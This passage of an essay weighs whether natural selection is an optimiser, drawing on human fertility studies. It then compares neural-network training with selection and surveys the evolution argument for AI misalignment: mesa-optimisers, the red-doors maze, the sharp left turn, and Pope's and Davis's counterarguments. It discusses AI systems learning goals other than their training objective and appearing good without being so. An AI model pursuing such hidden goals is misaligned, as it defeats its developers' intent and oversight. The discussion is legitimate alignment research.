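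Only selected function links the person's behaviour to fitness, and that link is loose. A taste for sugar leads people to eat, which gives them energy, which helps them survive and so reproduce. Selection favoured the taste because of this whole chain of effects. Okasha notes that calling one effect "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and Goetz chose the last one, reproduction.

Internal representation seems the best of the four criteria for attributing values, provided that the representation guides flexible behaviour. A thermostat has a representation of sorts but cannot learn or choose between methods. Okasha also regards representation as the most promising basis for treating goals as objective, though he doubts that any experiment can supply a fully explicit criterion.

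Dickinson's method could also be used to test Goetz's claim. If people valued sex only as a means to reproduction, then learning that it could not lead to a child should remove its appeal, just as learning that the shop has no chocolate removes the reason to drive there. Most people still find sex appealing when they know it cannot lead to a child. If some people fail to respond to fitness because they have never heard of it, then fitness is not a goal they represent. People who do understand the theory seldom give up contraception because of it.

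### Any behaviour maximises something

Defenders of the claim that people maximise fitness, or some other quantity, can always make it true by choosing the quantity after seeing what people do. For anything that a person or a stone does, they can define a function that equals 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 otherwise. The behaviour maximises this function, but the function is useless because a function defined the same way would have fitted any other behaviour equally well.

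A claim about maximisation has content when we limit what the function may depend on and use it to predict behaviour we have not yet seen. Birch reports that Okasha can explain away many apparent examples of irrational behaviour by choosing a suitable utility function, such as one that includes benefits to relatives or a dislike of inequality. This does not work for the organisms that take B's gamble. If utility depends only on the number of offspring, and more are better, no utility function makes an even chance of 1 or 8 offspring preferable to an even chance of 1 or 9.

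Goetz's thesis is not trivial in this way, because he named the quantity in advance. That also makes contraception evidence against it. He could protect the thesis by saying that human behaviour only "generally" increases fitness, but the thesis would then describe a past tendency, and we would still need another reason to call fitness a terminal value.

### Adaptation-executers

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that evolved because it helped ancestors reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation when it does what the trait makes it do, whether or not this still helps it reproduce. Yudkowsky used their contrast as the title of a 2007 post.

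In their 1987 chapter *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby argued that researchers had taken a "wrong turn" by applying evolutionary theory directly to what people do instead of using it to look for the psychological mechanisms that produce behaviour. In a later review, they describe the brain as a computer whose programs selection kept or discarded according to how well they solved problems that affect reproduction. Evolutionary theory can then explain why a program exists without implying that the program calculates fitness.

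In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution did not build creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need a separate appetite, because it would know that it has to eat to reproduce, and it would stop eating fatty food if it learned that the food had become harmful.

His explanation is that rewards evolved before planning. An animal that cannot reason as humans do cannot foresee that a child who eats fat now will be more likely to survive the winter, but its brain can make fat taste good. Such a reward closely follows the behaviour and is only distantly linked to reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get more of what already felt rewarding. Adding planning to the existing rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them all with a single concept of fitness, and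 evolution cannot redesign a whole brain at once.

This is a plausible history more than a tested one, and it allows for sophisticated adaptations. Goetz mentioned psychologists who think that evolution gave people the ability to work out which behaviour suits their current environment. A mechanism that accurately estimated how each choice would affect the number of surviving descendants, and chose on that basis, would be an adaptation and also very close to a fitness-maximiser. How human minds compare with such a mechanism is an empirical question. Where the old rewards still reliably lead to offspring, a person who seeks rewards and a person who seeks fitness may behave the same way, but cheap sugar and reliable contraception give them reasons to behave differently.

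## Evidence on whether humans act to maximise reproduction

A small family does not by itself show that parents failed to maximise fitness. The human population grew very slowly for most of history, so women must have averaged only slightly more than two children who lived to become parents. To test whether parents maximise fitness, researchers have to work out how many descendants the same parents would have had if they had behaved differently. Pettifor and colleagues did this for great tits by moving chicks between nests.

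A fitness maximiser would sometimes have fewer babies than it could, because having fewer can leave more survivors. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. If a mother can keep half of eight children alive, or three quarters of six, she does better with six, because 4.5 survive on average instead of 4. In a hypothesis quoted in the National Academies' *Offspring* (2003), Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado used this kind of reasoning to propose that humans should have evolved the fertility and mortality patterns that contribute most to the future gene pool, given their bodies, societies and surroundings.

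### Foragers, farmers and herders

Among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, births were 48 months apart on average. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) describe a 1989 analysis in which Nicholas Blurton Jones and colleagues calculated that a 48-month gap would leave a mother with the most surviving children. The women therefore spaced their births as a fitness maximiser would. But when Hill and Hurtado ran a similar analysis on the Ache of Paraguay, they found that births were further apart than the optimum, so a maximiser would have had babies more often.

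Both results depend on comparing different women, which can mislead. A healthy, well-fed woman may have babies close together and still keep them alive, which makes short gaps look safer than they would be for other women. In the Gambia, women with more haemoglobin after a birth had both shorter gaps and higher child survival. Kaplan and Lancaster note that the same problem arises in other species, where experimenters can avoid it by changing the number of young. Because of this problem, the Ache women may have been closer to their own optimum than the analysis suggests.

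Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow families for three generations. They found evidence that the more children a mother had, the less well those children survived and reproduced. In such conditions, limiting births can be part of maximising fitness.

Humans may have failed to maximise reproduction long before modern contraception. Kaplan and Lancaster report suggestive evidence that male herders married fewer wives than their wealth allowed, so that each child would inherit more animals. A man maximising his reproduction would have married more wives, unless the larger inheritances eventually led to more descendants.

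### Albuquerque and Uppsala

People in industrial societies are much richer than foragers and lose far fewer children, yet have smaller families. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (2016) observes that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in these societies do not maximise fitness, which may be one reason they have been studied less. But two well-educated, wealthy children could in principle produce more descendants than five poor ones, in which case a parent maximising fitness would also have only two.

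Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested whether humans act to maximise reproduction in 1995, using interviews with men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They conducted 7,107 short interviews and 1,325 longer ones between 1990 and 1993, according to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002). Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children of their own to make up for having fewer siblings. A man who wanted to maximise his number of grandchildren would have had a larger family than these men typically did.

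Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, ran a larger test that followed families for longer. They studied 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants until the end of 2009. They considered this sample less likely to be biased than the Albuquerque one, which they describe as men recruited at service stations.

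To estimate each person's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues predicted how many more children each living descendant would have, based on age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each prediction by relatedness, which is ½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on, and added up the results. Someone whose two children would have no more children, and whose four grandchildren were each predicted to have 1.8 more, would score 4 × ¼ × 1.8, or 1.8.

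Small families did help children get ahead. Compared with people from families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower (a standard deviation measures how widely people vary). Some of these disadvantages persisted to the great-grandchildren of the original parents. But people from the largest families had slightly higher estimated fitness, by 0.12 standard deviations.

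Members of the Uppsala group had 1.7 children on average. The number of grandchildren and later descendants they had rose linearly with the number of children. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the best number of children for long-term fitness was far above 1.7. A person in Sweden acting to maximise reproduction would have had far more children than was usual, even if those children got somewhat less schooling and income.

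This study also compares different people, and those who had six children may have been healthier or better supported than those who had one. The relationship was a straight line for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds, which makes wealth an unlikely explanation but does not rule out health. Still, 1.7 could be the optimum only if having an extra child lost a typical family about as many later descendants as it added, which is hard to believe in a country where nearly all children survived.

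The fitness estimate also leaves out help to relatives, so it doesn't count what a childless aunt did to help raise her nephews. But if such help had greatly increased reproduction, the relatives would have had large families, and there is little sign of that in a group that averaged 1.7 children.

### Falling birth rates

The Swedish pattern has since spread to most of the world. The United Nations puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The replacement level, at which each generation just replaces the last, is about 2.1 where few children die. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) cites United Nations figures showing that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68 percent of the world's people, are below 2.1.

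Economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility has fallen below replacement for the first time. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the United Nations does. The exact year fertility fell below replacement is uncertain. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), the gap is only a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be smaller than the margin of error.

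If people used their resources to maximise reproduction, richer people would usually have more surviving children. In 1986, Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of human behaviour by pointing out that high-status families in modern societies did not use their advantages to have more children (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). Later data are mixed. Among Chilean women past childbearing age, those with higher socioeconomic status had fewer children, according to *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022). In Uppsala, by contrast, people from the highest-status families had slightly more children than people from the poorest, mainly because fewer of the men were childless.

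Kaplan and colleagues explain the general pattern by the kind of wealth people have. For foragers, nearly all wealth was food, and a well-fed woman's hormones made her more likely to conceive. Money and land have no such effect on fertility. Parents still invest in their children's skills, as their ancestors did, but schooling can take almost unlimited time and money. So parents decide to have only a few children, and reliable birth control lets them stop there.

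Part of the fall in birth rates may be unintentional. Kaplan and colleagues think that many educated people want two children but wait so long that they have fewer. If so, birth rates understate how many children people want. Low birth rates are still evidence against maximisation, because someone who put reproduction first would not delay it for a degree or a promotion, and would not aim for only two children.

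### What people want

Birth rates measure what people do, which is only indirect evidence of what they want. Nate Soares, who writes about AI alignment, instead asks people to imagine being offered a deal in which someone kills them and rearranges their atoms into a being that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can. A person who ultimately wanted only genetic fitness would consider this an excellent deal, but Soares expects people to find it abhorrent.

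People might refuse the replacement only because they are afraid of dying. Soares says he would accept a similar replacement if it served the values he would hold on reflection, so death is not his whole objection. He also describes a milder offer, in which nobody dies but someone replaces your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. If the change would make you less attractive to partners, they will correct for that too. Most people would presumably refuse this offer, although a fitness maximiser would accept it.

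Soares accepts that many people care deeply about their children, but doubts that they care about their children's genes as such. He asks whether parents would feel that nearly everything of value had been lost if their children moved into silicon bodies. Thought experiments like this are weaker evidence than real choices, because people can only guess what they would do. They also show only that fitness is not people's overriding goal, since a person could give it some weight but care more about other things.

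Sperm donation is a real choice of this kind. A man can have many genetic children this way without paying to raise any of them, so the cost of schooling cannot explain why he doesn't donate. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a LessWrong user called TekhneMakre, TekhneMakre says that few men are very interested in donating. Cannell replies that some go to extraordinary lengths to do it, even committing crimes that carry long prison sentences. Both can be right, since a few men behave roughly as fitness maximisers would, but most do not use this inexpensive way to have more offspring.

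### Whether people's desires have changed

Sotala thinks that contraception is a poor example of humans abandoning what selection favoured, because people have always limited their families. Anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. The Ache killed about a fifth of their children, partly because parents who are always on the move can carry only a few. In Sotala's view, sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want children and want to look after them, and most people still do. He cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 percent had children or wanted them.

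This is good evidence that the desires have persisted. But infanticide among foragers does not show that foragers also fell short of maximum reproduction. If a mother cannot feed two infants, abandoning one may leave her with more surviving children. In Uppsala, having fewer children brought no such benefit. Limiting births is an old practice, but it seems to have stopped increasing the number of descendants, at least in modern Sweden. One commenter similarly argued to Sotala that people have kept their old drives, but the effects of those drives on reproduction have changed. Sotala agreed, and objected only to the stronger claim that people now behave in ways unrelated to what selection favoured.

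The desire for children also has a limit that a desire for fitness would not have. Most parents who want two children and have two do not feel they have failed by not having a third, which would have given them more descendants.

Sotala also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, who have smaller families than farmers. The evidence for that difference is mixed. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) discuss earlier data showing no significant difference in fertility between foragers and farmers. Kaplan and Lancaster cite a later comparison of related cultures, in which a 10 percent greater dependence on agriculture was associated with about 0.2 more births per woman.

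Even if the difference is real, it is probably too small to explain modern birth rates. A woman who gave birth every 48 months between the ages of 19 and 39 would have six children. But foragers lost many more children than modern parents do, so the gap in surviving children is smaller.

### What human behaviour has achieved

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges the outcome by numbers. He says humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species, which he counts as an enormous success by evolution's own measure. He thinks it does not matter that many individuals leave no offspring, because that is true of most species. He also does not expect a successful brain to calculate fitness directly. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks the best design for so little power pursues many rough substitutes for fitness.

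Cannell is right that human numbers have grown enormously, to an estimated 8.2 billion in 2024 (United Nations, 2024). But a species can become this numerous even if nearly all its members have fewer children than they could. If there were 5 million people 10,000 years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, the population has grown by an average of only 1.9 percent per generation, which takes about 2.04 surviving children per woman.

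TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even in a shrinking population like the clones. Total population shows how well humans have done compared with other apes, but the Albuquerque and Uppsala studies are better evidence of whether people maximise their own fitness.

### What people would do with more power

Past population growth may also be a poor guide to what people would choose if they were less constrained. TekhneMakre argues that technology is useful for almost any goal, so people who wanted only comfort, art or company would still have invented farming and medicine, and their numbers would have risen as a side effect. People's goals become clearer once they no longer need things that also increase reproduction. TekhneMakre expects human fitness to end up very low once people have that much power.

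Cannell calls this circular because it assumes the success is temporary in order to show that it is not real. He would rather rely on what has happened so far. TekhneMakre answers that people's present intentions are also evidence from history. Many people already say they do not want a world full of copies of their genes, and some hope to leave DNA behind altogether.

This answers the charge of circularity but does not show that the prediction is true. The fall in birth rates gives it some support, since people have used their greater control over reproduction to have fewer children. But readers of Cannell's post argued that groups with high fertility would eventually replace the rest. Selection could then produce people who want children more strongly than people do now.

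That would require differences in fertility to be partly genetic, and some evidence suggests they are. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a study of 16,268 Swedish twins and their offspring. One twin's number of children matched the other's number of grandchildren more closely if the twins were identical. A future population might therefore come closer to maximising reproduction, although this would not show that people today want to. Birth rates are also changing much faster than genes usually do. Global fertility has fallen by about a third since 1990, in little more than one generation.

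## How training a neural network compares with natural selection

Most people do not try to have as many descendants as they can, and some writers on AI alignment take this as a warning that AI systems may not pursue what engineers train them for. The strength of this argument depends partly on how closely training resembles natural selection. The same equations describe selection and one simple kind of training, but most training differs from selection in ways that matter to the argument.

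### Gradient descent on a loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion of them. Given some text, a language model produces a score, or logit, for each possible next word. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by the total. If there are only two possible words, the difference between their logits is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other.

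Engineers choose a loss, a number that is higher when the network does worse. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 90 percent gives 0.11. Gradient descent, the reverse of gradient ascent, calculates the slope of the loss for each parameter and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

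Suppose two words have logits of 0, so each has a probability of 50 percent, and the first word is correct. The slope of the loss is −0.5 for the first logit and 0.5 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the logits become 0.05 and −0.05, so the log-odds of the correct word rise from 0 to 0.1. Its probability rises to 52.5 percent, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644. In a real network the logits depend on the parameters, and the program works backwards through the network to calculate the slope of the loss for each parameter.

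### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the network tries an action and receives a reward, but nobody supplies the correct answer. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. The policy-gradient method changes each parameter by

step size × (reward − expected reward) × slope of the log-probability of the action taken

Suppose that action A earns a reward of 1, action B earns 0, and the policy starts at even odds. The program samples A, and its reward is 0.5 above the expected reward of 0.5. The slope of A's log-probability is 0.5 with respect to A's logit and −0.5 with respect to B's. The update multiplies each slope by the extra reward of 0.5 and by the step size, so A's logit rises by a quarter of the step size and B's falls by the same amount. A's log-odds therefore rise by half the step size. If the step size is 0.1, A's probability goes from 50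 to 51.2 percent.

If the program had sampled B instead, B would have done 0.5 worse than expected, and the update would have been the same. Some versions of the method leave out the expected reward. Sampling A then raises A's log-odds by the whole step size and sampling B changes nothing, so the average increase is again half the step size.

The reward enters the update only as a multiplier. It affects how much more or less likely the network becomes to repeat what it has just done, but the update does not write a description of the reward into the network.

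### The link to the replicator equation

Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, a plain policy-gradient step changes the logit *y*(*a*) of action *a* by

Δ*y*(*a*) = η π(*a*)[*u*(*a*) − *ū*]

Here η is the step size, π(*a*) is the action's probability, *u*(*a*) is its reward and *ū* is the policy's average reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the factor π(*a*) makes learning slow when a good action is rare. The natural policy gradient removes it by using the Fisher metric, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the logits change. If each action has its own logit, the step becomes

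Δ*y*(*a*) = η[*u*(*a*) − *ū*]

These changes average to zero across the policy, so for small steps each action's log-probability changes by the same amount as its logit. In continuous time, with the step size absorbed into the unit of time, that means

dπ(*a*)/d*t* = π(*a*)[*u*(*a*) − *ū*]

This is the replicator equation with actions in place of clonal types, probabilities in place of population shares, and rewards in place of fitness. A policy that learns this way shifts probability between actions just as selection shifts a population between clones.

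The plain method behaves differently. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the table shows how much one step raises the log-odds of choosing the better action, in multiples of the step size.

| Probability of the better action | Plain policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1 |

Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and then tails. By the time of the switch, a plain policy-gradient learner has almost stopped playing tails, so it is slow to resume. Their algorithm, which changes one line of the standard method, adapts much faster.

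The plain gradient and the replicator equation also treat equally good options differently. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that adjusts only how often it uses each of several fixed policies. They proved that the plain gradient eventually eliminates every policy that earns less than the best. If several policies tie for best, the one that was most common at the start keeps growing relative to the others. Suppose two policies earn 1 and a third earns 0, and the learner uses them 60, 20 and 20 percent of the time. The first policy's logit then rises three times as fast as the second's. Under the replicator equation, both policies would grow at the same proportional rate, so the ratio between them would stay at three to one.

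Some methods used in practice come close to the replicator equation. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) analyses a version of PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, and finds that its updates take the replicator form in continuous time, except that they use the network's estimates of how good each action is instead of the true values.

The match is exact only when every action has its own adjustable score. In a large network, the same parameters affect many outputs, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the answers to other questions. Selection among clones has no such side effect, because the success of type B does not alter type C. The closest biological counterpart is a gene that affects several traits.

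### Where training and selection part ways

Engineers write down the objective before training begins, and a program can compute the loss or reward for an output the network has never produced. Training therefore, unlike natural selection, meets the fifth condition on the checklist for optimisers.

Gradient descent also adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the loss. An animal with one harmful mutation and ten useful ones either leaves offspring or does not, so selection can separate the mutations' effects only over many generations. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), estimates that selection on human ancestors could add only a handful of bits of information to the genome per generation. That information also had to fit into 3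 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. Llama's parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much.

A training run usually adjusts a single network, so it has no equivalent of competing genes. A parameter cannot spread while harming the network, as a driving allele can spread while harming the animal that carries it, and no recombination breaks up combinations of parameters that work well. Some engineers train populations of networks and copy the most successful, which is closer to selection among clones.

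The objective can still move during training. In self-play, which AlphaGo used, the best tactics change as the opponent learns. Something similar can happen when engineers train a language model on human preferences. They often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and use its predictions as rewards. If they later retrain the reward model on newer answers, its new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

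| Condition | Training on a fixed loss or reward | Self-play | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function is fixed | Yes | The rules are, but the value of a tactic depends on the opponent | Only if fitness does not depend on competitors or a changing environment |
| Values are comparable over time | Yes | Only against the same opponents | Often not |
| The steps raise the function | Usually, if they are small | Each player improves against its current opponent | In simple models, but not in general |
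| Stopping points are maxima | Local ones at best, and engineers often stop sooner | There may be no stopping point | Sometimes |
| The objective is specified separately | Yes | Yes | No |

On the whole, training on a fixed objective is much closer to maximising in the mathematical sense than natural selection is. There are exceptions even when the reward is fixed, such as the policy-gradient method that Nota and Thomas studied.

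### Training objectives and learned objectives

A training process can meet all five conditions and still produce a network that pursues an objective other than the one it was trained on, or none. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system internally searches possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition, because it was designed to keep water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so.

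If a trained network runs a search of this kind, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and the training procedure the base optimiser. The training objective is the base objective, and the objective that the network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Many networks have no mesa-objective, because they do not run such a search. Image classifiers, for example, generally just map pictures to labels.

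One of their examples is a system rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so a network that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained system may go to the doors or to the red objects. Longer training in the same mazes would not determine which, because both objectives always earn the same reward there.

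Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the objective a system learns match the training objective. Outer alignment is the task of making the training objective match what the programmers intend. If a system is rewarded for reaching doors, inner alignment fails when it learns to seek red things instead, and outer alignment fails when it learns to seek doors but the programmers wanted it to leave the building.

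### The argument from evolution

The same paper uses human evolution as an illustration. Evolution is the base optimiser, human brains are mesa-optimisers, and a decision not to have children shows that the brain's objective differs from evolution's. Hubinger and colleagues do not rely heavily on this comparison. In a footnote they call it an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny, though they also count it as something of an existence proof.

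Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison much more. In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that even intensive training on an exact loss does not by itself make an AI represent that loss internally. Soares argued the same year that an AI system's capabilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment, as human abilities did when people built civilisations. He called this the sharp left turn. Their 2025 book returns to evolution in the chapter *You Don't Get What You Train For*. Their combined argument has three premises and a conclusion.

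1. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring whatever did best on one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not have inclusive fitness as their goal, and technology increasingly lets them get what they do want without reproducing.
3. Engineers train AI systems in a relevantly similar way.
4. So AI systems will probably not have their training objective as their goal, and the difference will matter most once they can do things that training did not cover.

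*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a forum post that rejects this argument, accepts a weaker one: selecting things by some criterion can produce something whose goal is not to satisfy that criterion as well as possible. One clear case is enough to establish this. But the original argument's conclusion includes the word "probably", which is justified only if human evolution is a good guide to what training usually does. Most critics attack the third premise.

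### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution adjusted genomes, not the connections in anyone's brain. Genomes affect how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each brain then learns for itself. A brain that made two updates a second for 20 years would make more than a billion in the time selection takes to shift gene frequencies once, and most of what it learned would be lost when the person died.

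On this account, a brain is trained on some combination of reward and accurate prediction, which does not include inclusive fitness, so it is unsurprising that people do not pursue fitness. Pope says that to reproduce this mismatch, AI developers would have to build a learner whose objective left out everything they cared about, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process had, and let it run unsupervised. In practice, they apply the objective directly to the network.

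This is a strong objection to treating evolution as a typical case of training, but it does not show that networks usually adopt their training objectives as goals. Even if learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, people's goals only loosely match the rewards that shaped them. For example, most people who believe a drug would give them intense pleasure do not want to become addicted to it. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also prefers the comparison with human learning, but thinks it leads to different conclusions from the comparison with evolution, and that experiments on language models are more relevant than either comparison.

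Pope also argues that modern life doesn't show what happens when a trained system meets new conditions, because no brain was trained on the savannah and then moved to a city with contraception and cheap sugar. People who grow up in cities learn there from the start, so he treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs. He is right about brains, but the genome stayed much the same while its surroundings changed, so the human case is still evidence about how a design that worked in one environment performs in another. The nearest equivalent in AI would be reusing an old training method on new data.

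He attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. He calculates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to escape, so he expects no comparable jump. He allows that progress could still become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who reviewed both sides of the debate in 2025, also thought evolution was a poor analogy for AI training, but he put more weight on the danger from systems that keep learning by themselves.

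Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training and natural selection differ greatly, and think that some of the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* suggests that selection produced real friendship because a small genome has little room for elaborate pretence, and genes that build a real friend are a simple way to make an animal that looks like a good friend. Gradient descent can store vastly more patterns, so it could produce friendly conversation without anything like friendship behind it. This is a guess about how friendship evolved, and the extra capacity could also make matters better, because a network with room for a detailed pretence also has room for a detailed account of what its engineers want.

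Language models can explain inclusive fitness, or a company's instructions for its own model. Yudkowsky gives ignorance of the concept as one reason people do not pursue fitness, and that reason does not apply to these models. But a system can represent a goal without having it, just as a biologist can understand fitness and still use contraception.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

Some critics compare training to selective breeding instead. Like Sotala's moth breeder, an engineer has a target in mind from the start, and can also choose the conditions under which the network learns. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, presents both sides through an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir.

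Simplicia points out that people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. If breeders selected dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty and friendliness, she would expect the dogs to stay roughly loyal and friendly even as they became cleverer than humans. Doomimir replies with cases where selection went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations was meant to make them breed less, but it produced insects that ate larvae. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

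The hens resemble defectors in the prisoner's dilemma. A hen can outdo the others by laying more eggs or by stopping them from laying, and selection on individual totals rewards both. The breeders got what they selected for, but it was not what they wanted. In Hubinger's terms this is a failure of outer alignment, so it does not show that a process with a well-chosen objective will produce a creature with a different goal. Simplicia similarly says that such results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about the selection pressures.

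Simplicia also argues that engineers can constrain a network's behaviour much more closely than selection constrained the behaviour of human ancestors. Selection depends only on which genes spread, which doesn't specify how an animal should live. A language model trains on billions of examples of the output it should produce, which rules out far more alternatives. Doomimir answers that companies then apply reinforcement learning, and that a system optimised to seem good to people will seem good whether or not it is. Simplicia replies that the reinforcement stage often includes a penalty for straying far from the original model, so the network is unlikely to learn behaviour that the original would almost never have produced.

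As she says, her reply depends on the network having learned most of its abilities by imitating people. The more of its ability comes from reinforcement, the less we can infer about its goals from a record of imitation. Breeding is a useful comparison for the fifth condition, since the breeder's target exists apart from the animals. But breeders still have to wait for useful variation to appear, and they work through the genome, so Pope's objection still applies to the comparison.

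### Genomes that cannot specify a goal

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* develops that objection. To produce people who cared only about fitness, selection would have had to find a genome that reliably gave adults a highly abstract goal in any environment they might grow up in. There may be no such genome of a reasonable size. Brains with that goal could still exist, and training adjusts something more like a brain than a genome. If so, the human case suggests that engineers would fail if they specified only a network's architecture and a few settings and left the rest to chance, which nobody is trying to do.

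The post also argues that people misdescribe evolution's supposed goal, because selection favours the spread of heritable traits, not of DNA molecules as such. An animal could make extra copies of its genome in every cell using little energy, but this would not increase its fitness. It therefore argues that there is little difference between caring about passing on one's traits and caring about passing on one's genes. It concludes that most people partly share evolution's "goal", and speculates that a stronger urge to reproduce might have prevented the Industrial Revolution and left fewer people alive today.

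One commenter replied that babies are easy to count but nobody could measure this last effect. The commenter added that people have far fewer babies than they could, which the Uppsala study supports.

The post's most general objection is that researchers now have better evidence than broad analogies. They can train networks and observe how the networks behave in unfamiliar conditions. Such analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, when there were no capable AI systems to study. Relying on them now is like estimating the casualties of a particular war from the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people, when reports from the war itself are available.

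If an analogy predicts other things correctly, that is also some reason to trust it. One participant in the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* listed parallels between the two processes. For example, people trying to trick a network usually win the arms race against those defending it, and arms races are also very common in evolution. Such parallels suggest that both processes produce solutions that work under the pressures they have already faced, but the parallels are too loose to predict what goals a network will have.

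### Which premises need selection to be an optimiser

Doomimir says that humans "were optimized for one thing only: inclusive genetic fitness". Taken literally, this version of the first premise is true only if selection is an optimiser in the mathematical sense, maximising one function that stayed fixed while human brains evolved. Recombination, competition and changing environments are reasons to doubt this, as is Sotala's view that selection favours particular traits. In a more modest version, the premise is only that genes tended to spread when they reproduced well in the conditions of the time, which can be true even if no quantity rises throughout the process.

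The claim that people do not have fitness as their goal is about people, so it does not depend on whether selection maximises anything. We do need a definition of inclusive fitness, so that we can compare what people do with what a maximiser would do. The evidence from Uppsala would be the same even if mean fitness had fallen in every generation of human history.

The strong claim that selection and training both search for the maximum of a given function is false, because only training has such a function. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement makes the more modest claim that both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is as required. In both processes, what a creature or network wants makes no difference as long as it behaves well enough. This similarity holds whether or not selection is an optimiser.

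The modest premises support the conclusion that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that shaped it, but not that they probably will. If the criterion kept shifting during human evolution, that may help explain why people never acquired it as a goal, and training on a fixed reward would not have that problem. The small size of the genome may also explain it, and neural networks do not have that limit.

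The problem raised by the red doors example remains even without the comparison with evolution. Low loss shows that a network does well on its training data, but it doesn't show how, and several different objectives may fit the same data. This applies even when training is an optimiser in the fullest sense.

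## Inferring an AI system's goals from what it was selected for

A system trained in the maze with red doors could have doors, red things or the reward itself as its goal, and we cannot tell which from its record in training. Some researchers try to narrow the possibilities by working out which motivations training tends to favour. Others test trained systems in situations where different motivations would lead to different behaviour.

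### What reward does to a network

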